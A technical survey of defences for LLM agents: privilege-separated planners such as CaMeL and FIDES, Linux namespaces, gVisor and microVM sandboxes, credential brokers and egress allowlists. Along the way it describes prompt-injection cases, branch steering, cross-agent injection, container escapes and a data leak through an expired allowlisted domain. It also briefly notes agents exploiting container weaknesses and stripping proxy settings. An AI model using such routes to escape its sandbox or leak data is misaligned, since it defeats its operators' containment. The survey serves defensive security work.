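When the researchers adapted an attack to the defence, it succeeded in 11 of 232 tasks, or 4.7%. They reran those 11 tasks five times each, saw no successes, and concluded that the original successes were largely due to chance. That may be right, but an attacker can keep trying. The reruns are also weak evidence that the true rate is lower, because 55 runs with a 4.7% chance of success each would produce no successes about 7% of the time.

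Developers can adjust the limit to suit the risk. Both utility and attack success tended to rise as the researchers increased the limit from 50 to 200 characters, although they measured utility on only 20 tasks.

### Plans written as code, and labels on data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL tracks every value to guard against corrupted ones, such as a false address for Bob. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before the agent fetches any data (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model like a function and stores the answer in a variable.

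The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and a value derived from others inherits their labels. Before every tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and either allows or refuses the call. The policy is also ordinary code, so injected instructions cannot override its decision.

Nikolaou and colleagues give an example in which an agent has to tell Bob about a meeting and looks for his address in a chat channel:

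| Step in the plan | Labels | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Read the channel and store the text as `messages` | `messages` is untrusted, since other people wrote it | The tool runs |
| Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address and store it as `email` | `email` is untrusted, because it comes from `messages` | The model returns an address, which may be false |
| Send "Meeting at 3pm" to `email` | The text is trusted, but the recipient is not | A policy that requires a trusted recipient refuses the call |

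An injection that substitutes the attacker's address now fails. However, the policy would also block Bob's real address, because the label records only where the address came from. To get the message sent, the user would have to supply the address or the developer would have to relax the policy.

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, uses labels but no fixed plan, and its planner chooses one tool call at a time. If a tool returns data that is less trusted than what the planner has read so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. This keeps the planner's context trusted, so the planner can still use powerful tools afterwards.

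FIDES combines labels using set operations. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. For trust, the system takes the union of the possible writers, since any of them could have influenced the result. A typical policy allows an action with real consequences only if everything that led to it is trusted, and allows a message only if every recipient may read all the data in it.

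FIDES can also let the planner see an answer of a restricted type, much as Jacob and colleagues do. For example, the planner can have the quarantined model check whether any of the emails contains a meeting request, and then it reads the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading them. The emails then influence the planner's choice of action by only a single bit. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark tests because most AgentDojo tasks don't need it.

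### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, which newer models surpassed long ago. An undefended agent carried out 152 injections. Hiding untrusted data in variables reduced this to 21, and adding the policy checks reduced it to zero. But with both defences, average utility across the four settings was about 50%, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. An ordinary agent with the same kind of policy checks but no variables scored 42%, so the variables recovered only part of the utility lost to the checks.

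Many of the tasks were lost because the policy worked as intended. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A policy based only on where text came from can't distinguish those instructions from an injection in the same file. Other tasks failed because the model mixed up variable names or made unnecessary calls, errors that a better model can reduce. Switching to OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's utility on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

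Figures for CaMeL need care because researchers often run it without policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. *Twin Agent* reports 30.9% utility for CaMeL on AgentDojo, less than half the figure for hints, but it cut the number of attempts CaMeL gets at producing a plan from 10 to 3. The original CaMeL paper reported about 35%, so the reduced number of attempts accounts for only a small part of the gap between CaMeL and hints.

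A policy can set different rules for different tools and arguments. FIDES can require a trusted recipient for a message while accepting untrusted text in the body. For the coding agent, a developer might let the bug report influence edits to a working copy but require trusted data for a release. The edited code would still carry the report's untrusted label, so a maintainer would have to review and approve it before release. That seems a reasonable point for human review, although the protection then depends on how carefully the maintainer reads the code.

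### Leaks that the labels miss

Labels protect data only where the system tracks them correctly. FIDES is designed to provide explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of tool calls, changing the secret data must not change what those calls write to places an outsider can see. This property doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues accept that gap because closing it would more or less mean forbidding any publicly visible action once the agent has read something secret.

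Garby and colleagues point out two gaps in CaMeL. One arises when a program changes a variable only if a secret condition is true. CaMeL updates the variable's label only if that branch runs, so when the condition is false, the variable keeps its public label even though its unchanged value reveals the secret. Computer scientists have known about this type of leak for decades, and a system that monitors only the steps a program executes can easily miss it.

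The other gap is in the ordinary Python loop that restarts CaMeL after a failure. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak one bit. Many security guarantees allow a one-bit leak, but this loop runs outside the tracked part of the system and can repeat the leak.

To close gaps like these, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every step of a computation passes it on. The conversation with the model also has a label. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including code a model writes while the agent runs. Roughly, changing the inputs an observer isn't allowed to see can't change the probabilities of what the observer does see, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Lean, a proof-checking system, has verified the proof.

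When an LLMbda program has to trust outside data, it does so with an explicit instruction called `endorse`. A reviewer can search for it and examine each use, which is much harder when the exceptions are built into the tracking itself. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda with its checks always on had about the same utility as CaMeL without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

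### False facts and wrong branches

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between control flow and data flow. Control flow is which tools an agent calls, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is the movement of values into the arguments of those calls and into the conditions. An injection that adds a release step to a bug-fix task attacks the control flow. A report that names the wrong file as the cause of a crash attacks the data flow, and it can do so without containing any instructions.

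Restricting what crosses between the reader and the actor protects data flow much less than control flow. A dishonest seller can't use a product review to give the shopping agent commands, but fake reviews can still raise the product's scores. Taking the median score protects against one extreme review but not against a majority of fakes. Jacob and colleagues state that their defence doesn't cover misinformation. Short hints have the same weakness, since a false description of a bug can fit into 100 characters and contains no command for the screening model to find.

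CaMeL and FIDES can do more, because their policies can block untrusted values from sensitive arguments. But if the task depends on a fact that only an untrusted source can supply, the policy has to either let it through or block the task. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that gets the quarantined model to return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person, as planned.

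False information can also send an agent down the wrong branch of a valid plan. Foerster and colleagues explored this by adapting CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through screenshots and clicks. Their planner never sees the screen, so it has to prepare for whatever the agent might find there, such as a login page or a cookie notice. Plans for computer use therefore averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. During a task, a separate vision model examines the screen, and its answers determine which branch the agent takes.

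Someone who controls part of a web page can't add a new action to such a plan but can mislead the vision model. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their tests, an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice led the agent to a different website. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because what a click does depends on what is at that point on the screen. Foerster and colleagues also tried checking the vision model's answers against the page's code and against a second vision model, but attacks got past both checks.

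The isolated agents kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest undefended agent tested, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. This figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, and someone would still have to identify the successful one. With a single attempt, the figure was 28%. A version based on FIDES, which consults the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for the CaMeL version.

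### When agents call other agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows that it can fail in a group of agents even if every one runs CaMeL. In the paper's database example, the coordinating agent asks a messaging agent to send a colleague a summary of information about job applicants. The summary contains an injection, which does no harm while it stays in the variables of the database agent and the coordinator. But the coordinator's plan inserts the summary into the text of its request to the messaging agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planner therefore reads the injected text as a trusted instruction and adds a step that emails the data to an outsider.

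The paper also proves a more general result for groups of agents that call each other as tools. If the agents can freely put the results of one call into the next, and at least one tool returns untrusted data, then that data can shape an agent's plan for some user request.

The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction that the receiving planner can read and a set of variables that it can't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on tool output. In tests with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the separate CaMeL agents had crossed from one agent to another in the way described above. The attacks weren't adapted to these defences, so the difference between 0.2% and zero may understate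 the benefit of the repair.

On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered utility by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Many of the failures occurred because a task needed a step that the planner had not anticipated. None of these tests used data-flow policies, which would probably have lowered utility further. Multi-CaMeL also has CaMeL's problem with variables that keep their label when a branch doesn't run.

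### Checking a plan before it runs

A plan written as code has the further advantage that software can examine it before the agent does anything. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, converts CaMeL's plan into a finite-state machine, a map of the points in the program and the possible steps between them. A program called a model checker then tests all the paths through this map against a set of rules. The rule for the message to Bob is:

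AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "at every point on every path", so the rule requires every direct message the agent sends to have a trusted recipient. If a plan breaks a rule, the model checker returns a path that violates it, and the privileged model uses that path to revise the plan before any tool runs.

Rules can also cover the order of events or require something to happen eventually. A security team might require its agent to confirm which machine is affected before disconnecting it, and to resolve or escalate every incident it opens. CaMeL has no natural way to express the requirement about incidents, because its policies apply to one tool call at a time. For the coding agent, a useful rule would be that the tests must run before any release.

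CaMeLoT could check 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo's tools. The others depend on information that is available only while the agent is running, such as who currently has access to a file. The two systems reached different outcomes on 16 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. In a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but Nikolaou and colleagues had deliberately chosen mostly rules that CaMeL could not check.

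The model checker covers every possible number of loop repetitions, so it sometimes rejects a plan that would have been safe. A plan can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong. On 22 of the AgentDojo tasks, both systems permitted a plan that didn't do what the user had asked. For the coding agent, the model checker could establish that the tests always run before a release, but not that the bug in the stranger's report exists.

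## Namespace isolation: restricting what an agent's process can see

Privilege separation doesn't stop a malicious test or install script from using everything the developer's account can use. Namespaces can block access to most of it.

### What a namespace does

A process asks the kernel for things by name or number, such as a file's path or another process's ID. A namespace changes what those names and numbers refer to. The Linux manual pages' *namespaces(7)* defines it as a wrapper around a system resource that makes the processes inside appear to have their own copy. If one of them changes the resource, the others in the namespace see the change, but processes outside do not. Linux has eight kinds:

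| Namespace | What it isolates | What the coding agent's test run loses sight of |
|---|---|---|
| Mount | The file systems that make up the tree of files | The home directory, keys and other projects, if the sandbox leaves them out |
| Process | Process IDs | The developer's editor, browser and other running programs |
| Network | Network devices, addresses and ports | The machine's connections, and local services such as a test database |
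| User | User and group IDs, and the special powers attached to them | The real superuser account |
| Inter-process communication | Certain message queues and shared memory | Data that other programs exchange this way |
| Host name | The machine's name and domain | A name that may identify the owner or company |
| Control group | The top of the tree in which Linux keeps resource limits | Where its own limits sit among those of other services |
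| Time | Clocks that count from when the machine started | How long the machine has been running, though not the date |

The first four provide most of the security. In a process namespace, for example, process IDs start again at 1, according to *pid_namespaces(7)* in the Linux manual pages. A malicious test running inside the namespace can't shut down the developer's editor outside it, because the test has no process ID for the editor.

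A process inherits its parent's namespaces, so anything the tests start stays in the same sandbox. Whether a new namespace hides anything depends on its type. A new network namespace has no connection to the outside until the sandboxing tool adds one. But a new mount namespace starts as a copy of the old one, so all the developer's files, including any keys, stay visible until the tool removes them from the namespace or switches to a different root directory.

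Creating most kinds of namespace requires administrator privileges, but since Linux 3.8 any process can create a user namespace. The process receives full privileges inside that namespace and can use them to create the other kinds. This lets a coding tool build a sandbox on a laptop without asking for the administrator's password. It also lets ordinary programs reach kernel code that previously only administrators could use, so some Linux distributions restrict the feature.

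The kernel keeps a map between the user IDs inside and outside. If the developer's account has the number 1000, the map might be a single line:

`0 1000 1`

The numbers are the first ID inside, the first ID outside, and the number of IDs the line covers. A process in this sandbox has ID 0, the ID of the superuser, or root. When it opens a file, the kernel converts the ID back to 1000 before checking permissions. Root in the sandbox can, for instance, change the sandbox's host name. According to the Linux manual page *user_namespaces(7)*, it can't load a kernel module, set the machine's date or create a device, because no namespace covers those operations and they need privileges outside the sandbox.

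With this map, a malicious test can't read files reserved for the real root. But it has the same permission as the developer to read the developer's keys, so the mount namespace has to leave them out.

### Limits, filters and access rules

Most sandboxes combine namespaces with other kernel features that do different jobs.

Control groups limit how much memory and processor time a group of processes may use. Without them, a runaway test can use up the machine's memory even when it runs in a full set of namespaces. A control-group namespace hides where a process sits in the tree of control groups, but doesn't set any limits.

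A system-call filter, which Linux calls seccomp, restricts the kinds of request a process may make to the kernel. It can forbid mounting a file system, but it can't distinguish opening a source file from opening a private key, because it can't read the path. It mainly protects the kernel itself, since an attacker generally can't exploit a bug in kernel code that the process can't call.

Landlock lets a program give up its own access to certain files or network ports, without an administrator's help, before it starts something untrusted. Everything the program starts afterwards inherits the same restrictions. Landlock can keep a process from reading a private key, much as a mount namespace that omits the key does, but the file is still visible at its path and the kernel refuses to open it.

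Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers on a cluster of machines, uses the word "namespace" differently, for a named group of containers and other objects. Grouping them prevents name clashes and lets administrators attach permissions and quotas to the group. Containers in two Kubernetes namespaces may run on the same machine and share its kernel, and by default they can connect to each other over the network. Moving a coding agent to a separate Kubernetes namespace therefore makes it easier to write policies for the agent, but adds no barrier between the agent's processes and the machine.

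### One command in a container, in gVisor and in a microVM

An ordinary container is a group of processes with their own namespaces, resource limits and usually a system-call filter. When a test inside the container opens a file, the request goes straight to the host machine's kernel, which also serves every other program on the machine. The kernel looks up the path in the container's mount namespace and returns the file or an error.

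A malicious test can get from the container to the host if the kernel has an exploitable bug in code the container can call, if the program that created the container set it up incorrectly, or if the owner gave the container more access than it needs.

gVisor, an open-source project that began at Google, puts another kernel in between. This kernel is an ordinary program that reimplements much of Linux. It intercepts the test's request and handles it in its own code, and it turns to the host's kernel only for what it can't do alone, using a much smaller set of system calls. A bug in the way Linux handles some obscure call usually doesn't matter, because the test's call never gets that far. An attacker would normally have to take over gVisor's kernel first and then find a second flaw, in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor is still allowed to use.

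In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, a demonstration on the gVisor project's blog, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agents in separate sandboxes, with more sandboxes for the chat server, the web browser and the models. Some of the containers ran as root. Perot and Chen don't consider this a risk, because root in a gVisor sandbox doesn't have root's powers on the host. They had no particular reason to trust the browser package they wanted to use, and building it meant running its scripts, so they built it in a temporary gVisor sandbox and ran the result in another. The same precaution would suit the coding agent when it installs packages.

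The demonstration also needed some exceptions. The sandbox with the models had to use the machine's graphics processors. gVisor passes requests to these processors through to the host's driver, so a process in that sandbox could again exploit flaws in the driver. Another sandbox had to share a communication socket with its neighbour. Some software needed changes because the usual way of looking up containers by name didn't work with gVisor's separate network code.

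A microVM is a virtual machine with very few virtual devices, which makes it quick to start and leaves less code to attack. Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services, is the best-known example. Each microVM has its own complete Linux kernel, called the guest kernel, which receives the test's request and looks up the path on a virtual disk. The guest kernel needs the host only for operations such as reading a block from that disk or sending a network packet, which the Firecracker process on the host carries out.

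An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls the virtual machine but not the host. To reach the host, they need a flaw in Firecracker's devices or in the host kernel's or processor's support for virtual machines. If the flaw is in Firecracker, they end up in a process that Firecracker's recommended set-up confines with namespaces and a system-call filter, so they need another flaw to get out.

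The host kernel is part of the trusted computing base in all three designs, but untrusted code can call much less of it in the last design than in the first.

### What the stronger boundaries cost

Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), an essay on the company's blog, quotes Firecracker's specification of a 125-millisecond start and less than 5 MB of extra memory. The 5 MB covers Firecracker's own process. The guest kernel and the tests also need memory, and will use far more than that for a large project. A container has no kernel of its own to start, so it avoids the guest kernel's overhead. gVisor adds overhead mainly to system calls, so it slows a test suite that opens thousands of small files more than one that mostly computes.

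Docker's own sandbox for coding agents uses different virtual-machine software, which takes seconds to start. That delay would matter to someone who creates dozens of sandboxes a minute for very short tasks. In the essay's test, building the same website took 1 minute 45 seconds on a laptop and 1 minute 29 seconds in the sandbox. With one run of each, the difference is probably noise, but the test suggests that the overhead is small for this kind of job. One software library failed in the sandbox because it assumed a different memory page size, and finding the cause took half an hour. Each sandbox also keeps its own copy of everything it downloads.

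The coding agent might work on a bug for an hour, so a few seconds at the start hardly matter. Avoiding that delay is a weak reason to choose a plain container for a job like this, although compatibility can still be a good one.

### What coding agents use

Coding tools differ in how much of the agent they isolate. In late 2025, Claude Code and Codex both ran as ordinary programs on the developer's machine and could confine the shell commands the model issued. On Linux, Claude Code's optional sandbox used bubblewrap, a small tool that sets up namespaces, while Codex used Landlock and a system-call filter. On macOS, which has no namespaces, both used Apple's built-in sandbox.

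This arrangement covers the coding agent's test run, where most of the third-party code runs. The host program runs outside the sandbox with all the access of the developer's account, so a flaw in it can do harm without a sandbox escape.

Docker's product runs the entire agent, including the host program, in a microVM with its own kernel and its own copy of Docker. The agent runs as root inside the microVM because it has legitimate reasons to install packages and build containers. The design aims to contain the consequences of those actions rather than prevent them. The product supports eight coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. Cloud services that run agents' code use similar boundaries. According to Docker, Modal uses gVisor and E2B uses Firecracker.

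The virtual machine still has one deliberate opening, the project folder. The microVM and the laptop share this folder so that the developer gets the agent's changes, and an edit in the microVM appears on the laptop immediately. Some files in such a folder run automatically during routine work, such as Git hooks when the developer commits a change and build scripts when the developer builds the project. If a compromised agent alters one of these files, the altered code later runs on the laptop with the developer's full access, and the attacker doesn't need to break out of the virtual machine.

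A stronger boundary wouldn't help with this, because the developer carries the code across it. Docker recommends treating the folder like a contribution from a stranger and having the agent work on a separate branch. Git hooks need a separate check because they aren't part of any branch and don't show up when Git lists the changes. The developer can also give the agent its own copy of the repository and bring back only changes that a person has reviewed, which leaves the hooks behind.

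### How isolation fails

A flaw in the program that sets up a container can let a process escape. Docker and many other tools use runc to create the namespaces and start the container's first process. The container escape that Rashidi confirmed came from a flaw in runc, patched in 2024, that left the container with an open handle to a directory on the host. The mount namespace didn't prevent the escape because it controls what a path refers to, and a process with an open handle doesn't need a path from the container's own root. The patched version closes such handles before the container's program starts.

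runc's maintainers fixed three more flaws in November 2025. In these, a malicious container could redirect some of runc's own file operations while runc was setting it up. The repair was to make runc verify that it was working on the file it intended. All of these flaws belong to the short period in which runc still has the host's privileges but is already dealing with material that an attacker may have prepared. Owners can fix them by updating runc, without changing their containers, but they have to know which of their tools include a copy of it.

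Other helper programs have the same weakness. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit acts on the host to give containers access to graphics processors. In May 2026, two teams at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays researchers for working exploits, used flaws in the toolkit to run code on the host from inside a container. Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that the first team needed only one bug.

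Containers share the host's kernel, which enforces their namespaces, so an attacker who controls the kernel can bypass them. Over the contest's three days, four entries used kernel bugs to turn an ordinary account on Red Hat Enterprise Linux into the superuser, though one relied partly on a bug that was already known. Not every such exploit works from inside a container, because a system-call filter may block something it needs. The usual defenses are prompt kernel updates, tighter filters, and gVisor or a microVM for unreviewed code.

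Virtual machines have flaws as well. Childs reports that on the contest's last day, a team earned $200,000 by using a memory bug to break out of a virtual machine on VMware ESXi and run code in a second one on the same server. ESXi is a much larger product than Firecracker. The organisers also offered $100,000 for an escape from Firecracker, but the results list no attempts. This is only weak evidence of Firecracker's strength because, according to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), the organisers had too many submissions to admit them all and an unusual number of contestants withdrew.

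Owners can also undo the isolation themselves. Docker's "privileged" mode removes most of a container's restrictions, and giving a container control of the host's Docker service amounts to giving it control of the host. People who run coding agents have a particular reason to do one or the other, because many projects need Docker for their builds and tests. It is safer to run a second copy of Docker inside the sandbox, as both Docker's product and Perot and Chen's demonstration do.

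An agent may find such mistakes without an outside attacker. Rashidi cites benchmark tests in which frontier models found and exploited known kinds of container weakness. An agent that treats its sandbox as an obstacle to its task is therefore a threat to the sandbox, and a container that was adequate for ordinary buggy code may not be enough for the agent.

### Coding agents at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

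The Berlin contest was the first Pwn2Own with a category for coding agents. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) summarises the rules, which required contestants to attack through something they controlled, such as a web page or repository, while the agent was doing a common task. Jailbreaks counted only if they crossed a security boundary, and flaws that appear only when the user has switched off the permission checks didn't count. The category therefore tested roughly the situation in which a coding agent's owner has made no obvious mistake and some of the agent's input comes from strangers.

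Ten of the eleven attempts worked:

| Target | Attempts | Worked, with a new flaw | Worked, with a known flaw | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Code (3 attempts) and Claude Desktop (1) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

These counts combine the first day's results with those Childs gives for the second and third days. Contestants in this category earned $205,000 of the contest's $1,298,250 total.

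A "known" flaw is one the vendor had already heard about or an earlier contestant had used. The exploits in that column still worked on stage, so the zero for new flaws in Anthropic's products doesn't mean the products withstood the attacks. The order of the attempts was random, and Trend Micro says two of the four entries against Claude used bugs that had already come up earlier in the contest. The numbers are too small, and the contestants' choice of targets too uneven, to rank the three vendors. They do show that skilled people with a few weeks to prepare could compromise products from all three.

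The vendors get time to repair the flaws before the details become public, so the results alone don't show how many of the exploits had to get past a sandbox. Trend Micro's general account suggests that most of the trouble lay outside the sandbox, and it traces the problems in all three tools to similar sources. Agents rely on older developer tools with powerful features that become a liability when used on a stranger's files. Agents also ask users to accept risks that the users may be unable to judge. Neither problem is a flaw in the kernel or in a virtual machine.

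The contest organisers have since paid for more exploits of coding tools, at the October event in Ireland (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). It seems safest to assume that the host program will have exploitable flaws for some time, which favours putting the whole agent inside the boundary instead of only its shell commands. An attacker who took over the host program would then start in a disposable microVM, with the project folder and whatever credentials and network access the agent was using there.

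## What an isolated agent can still reach: credentials, network destinations and shared services

An agent can do serious harm from inside a sandbox that works as designed. If a company puts a release token in a coding agent's microVM, the agent can publish a malicious release without escaping the microVM. How much damage an agent can do depends on what the owner left inside the sandbox and which outside systems the agent can contact.

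### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. Access controls can stop the program from reading the customer's other files, but not from passing its input to the program's author. The confinement problem is to prevent such leaks by ensuring that the program can transmit information only to the program that called it. Lampson noted that the customer usually sees no sign of a leak, whereas wrong answers at least leave evidence.

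A confined program can leak information through storage, such as a file that it writes and an outsider reads later. It can also leak information through legitimate channels, meaning output that it has to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for using the program, which the program's author must see and which can encode a few bits even in a very restricted format. The 3rd route is covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the speed of the machine.

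The coding agent's most important legitimate channel is the pull request. The GitHub attack that Dongol analysed leaked private information through this channel. No sandbox can close it, because the company runs the agent to produce pull requests.

Lampson's simplest solution is total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. He called this "quite impractical", since even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. A more usable rule, transitivity, requires any program that a confined program calls to be either trusted or confined too. An agent calls many programs, including a model service, package registries and caches, and their owners have seldom checked them against this rule.

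Lampson dealt only with leaks, but an agent can also use an open channel to change things, for example by deleting a branch or publishing a release.

### Credentials inside the sandbox

Secrets often get into a sandbox with the project's own files. Anthropic's guide to deploying Claude Code warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose credentials, and suggests copying in only the source files the agent needs. The security company GitGuardian scanned 69.6 million public repositories and found at least one hard-coded secret in 4.61% of them, though some may no longer have worked.

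Credentials are also commonly stored in environment variables, which are named values that a process receives from the program that started it. Any command the agent runs can normally read them. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, reports an audit that found credentials in shell start-up files, in settings files in the agents' workspaces, and in configuration files that every account on the machine could read.

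Cloud metadata services are easier to overlook because they involve no file. A program on a cloud machine can query a local address for information about the machine, which often includes temporary credentials for the machine's role. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore runs each agent in a Firecracker microVM and supplies the role's credentials this way, according to BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*. The microVM's boundary doesn't protect these credentials, because the metadata service makes them available inside it.

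*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes what IBM's testers found in two proprietary agent products in 2025. The first, an assistant that fixes GitHub issues much like the coding agent, ran in a container that could reach cloud storage holding copies of other repositories that used the assistant. The second was a platform for building chatbots. Its containers held root certificates and environment variables that pointed to internal services, and nothing restricted their outbound connections.

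The GitHub assistant's developers assumed that their cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it had previously hosted ordinary applications. But a stranger could get this assistant to run commands by filing a bug report. Two products are too few to show how common such mistakes are, although both came from companies with formal security reviews.

### Credential brokers

The usual remedy is a credential broker, a program outside the sandbox that holds the credentials. The agent sends a request without a credential, and the broker checks the destination and applies any other rules. If the broker approves the request, it adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the response. In *Caging the Agents*, the broker runs in a separate container beside each agent and also limits the size and frequency of requests. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on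 Kubernetes, gives the credentials to tool servers behind a gateway. The agent has no network route to the cluster's control interface, so it can change the cluster only by calling a tool on one of those servers.

Most services use HTTPS, which encrypts traffic all the way from the sandbox to the service, so a broker in between can't add credentials to the agent's requests. One solution is a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes its own request to the service. Another is to install a certificate in the sandbox that lets the broker decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic. This works for most web services without a new tool for each, but it lets the broker read everything the agent sends and makes the broker an important part of the trusted computing base.

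Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI. They ran code in its sandbox that made a logged-in request to GitHub and then searched for the credential. The request succeeded, but the credential did not appear in the environment variables, the usual file locations or the request as the code prepared it. It also did not appear in responses from websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and the cloud metadata services did not respond. All 16 security checks passed. A connection to a second service failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request, but this leaked nothing.

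The vendor's test was small and did not include redirects or a permitted service that an attacker had taken over. It is reasonable evidence that the broker hides credentials under normal conditions.

Hiding a credential doesn't prevent its misuse. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score several threats on a scale up to 25. They estimated that the broker cut the risk from secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but the risk from connections with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. The broker can still become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. A hijacked coding agent can't read the release token, but it can ask the broker to publish a malicious release, and the broker will add the token.

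A broker still helps because the attacker can't steal the token. Cline's stolen token kept working after the company removed the vulnerable workflow. An attacker who can only send requests through a broker loses access when the owner shuts down the sandbox.

The broker's rules can also be narrower than the token's permissions. For the coding agent, they might allow only reading issues and opening pull requests in one repository. O'Reilly gives the example of a purchasing agent whose payments go through a fixed check on the amount and the vendor, whatever led the agent to request them. Such rules are most useful for blocking actions the agent never needs to take. If the coding agent's job includes making releases, a rule that allows releases in general also allows bad ones, unless a person approves each one.

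### Network destinations

An egress allowlist specifies the only outside destinations a sandbox may contact. The allowlist in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* only lets the agent look up network names, call the tool gateway and contact one model service. Sandboxes that run code usually get no outside access. The allowlist uses names instead of IP addresses because the addresses of outside services change.

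Coding agents tend to need more than this. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in restricted environments, uses a list of 205 allowed domains adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web. According to Anthropic's guide, an agent can send data to any domain on its list, so each of the 205 is a possible route for leaking data.

More detailed rules can help. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a technical report on training a model, checks each request's path and type as well as its destination. Rules like these can allow downloads from a site while blocking uploads to it. The proxy can also change a sandbox's rules partway through a job, allowing broad access during set-up and then switching to stricter rules before the agent's first command. When it switches, it closes every connection opened under the old rules. The coding agent's owner could use this to install the project's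 known dependencies before the agent reads any bug reports.

An allowlist is effective only if the agent cannot bypass it. Many tools take their proxy setting from an environment variable, and *Arctic-SWE* (2026), another training report, notes that the model can see and remove this variable. In the report's words, "Proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment." The network itself therefore has to block traffic that avoids the proxy. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a separate component handles every packet from a sandbox and passes on only what the policy allows, whether the sandbox uses gVisor or a microVM.

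A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic must rely on the destination name supplied by the program in the sandbox. Anthropic's lightweight sandbox works this way by default, and its guide warns that code inside may be able to reach hosts that aren't on the proxy's allowlist. The guide recommends a decrypting proxy for anyone who needs a stronger guarantee.

Even with perfect enforcement, a permitted site may have users the owner doesn't trust. The coding agent has to reach GitHub, where an attacker can also have an account. A rule that names only the host can't distinguish the company's repositories from the attacker's.

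The owner of a listed domain can also change. In 2025, researchers at the security company Noma examined Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. They found that text a stranger typed into a sales enquiry form could make an agent send customer data to an outside website. Salesforce's list of trusted sites should have prevented this, but one listed domain had expired, and the researchers re-registered it for about five dollars, according to O'Reilly. Salesforce's controls then treated data sent to the researchers as normal traffic to a trusted site.

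Noma reported the problem to Salesforce on July 28, and Salesforce introduced stricter checks on September 8, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce took back the domain and now stops its agents from sending output to addresses that aren't on its trusted list, as The Hacker News (2025) reports. This fix works only if the list stays accurate. The original control failed because nobody had rechecked a domain once judged safe, so the owner of an allowlist needs to review who controls each entry and remove those the agent no longer uses.

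### Services that sandboxes share

A company that runs many agents may not want each sandbox to contact public package registries. It can instead set up a package mirror, an internal server that downloads packages, keeps copies and supplies them to the sandboxes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says a mirror reduces dependence on outside services, and the company can also use it to set which package versions the agents get.

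A mirror that fetches packages on request needs internet access, and every sandbox needs access to the mirror. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, the mirror must therefore be trusted or confined. It isn't confined if it can contact the internet freely, and a large server product with many features is hard to trust. An agent that finds a flaw in the mirror may be able to reach the internet through it.

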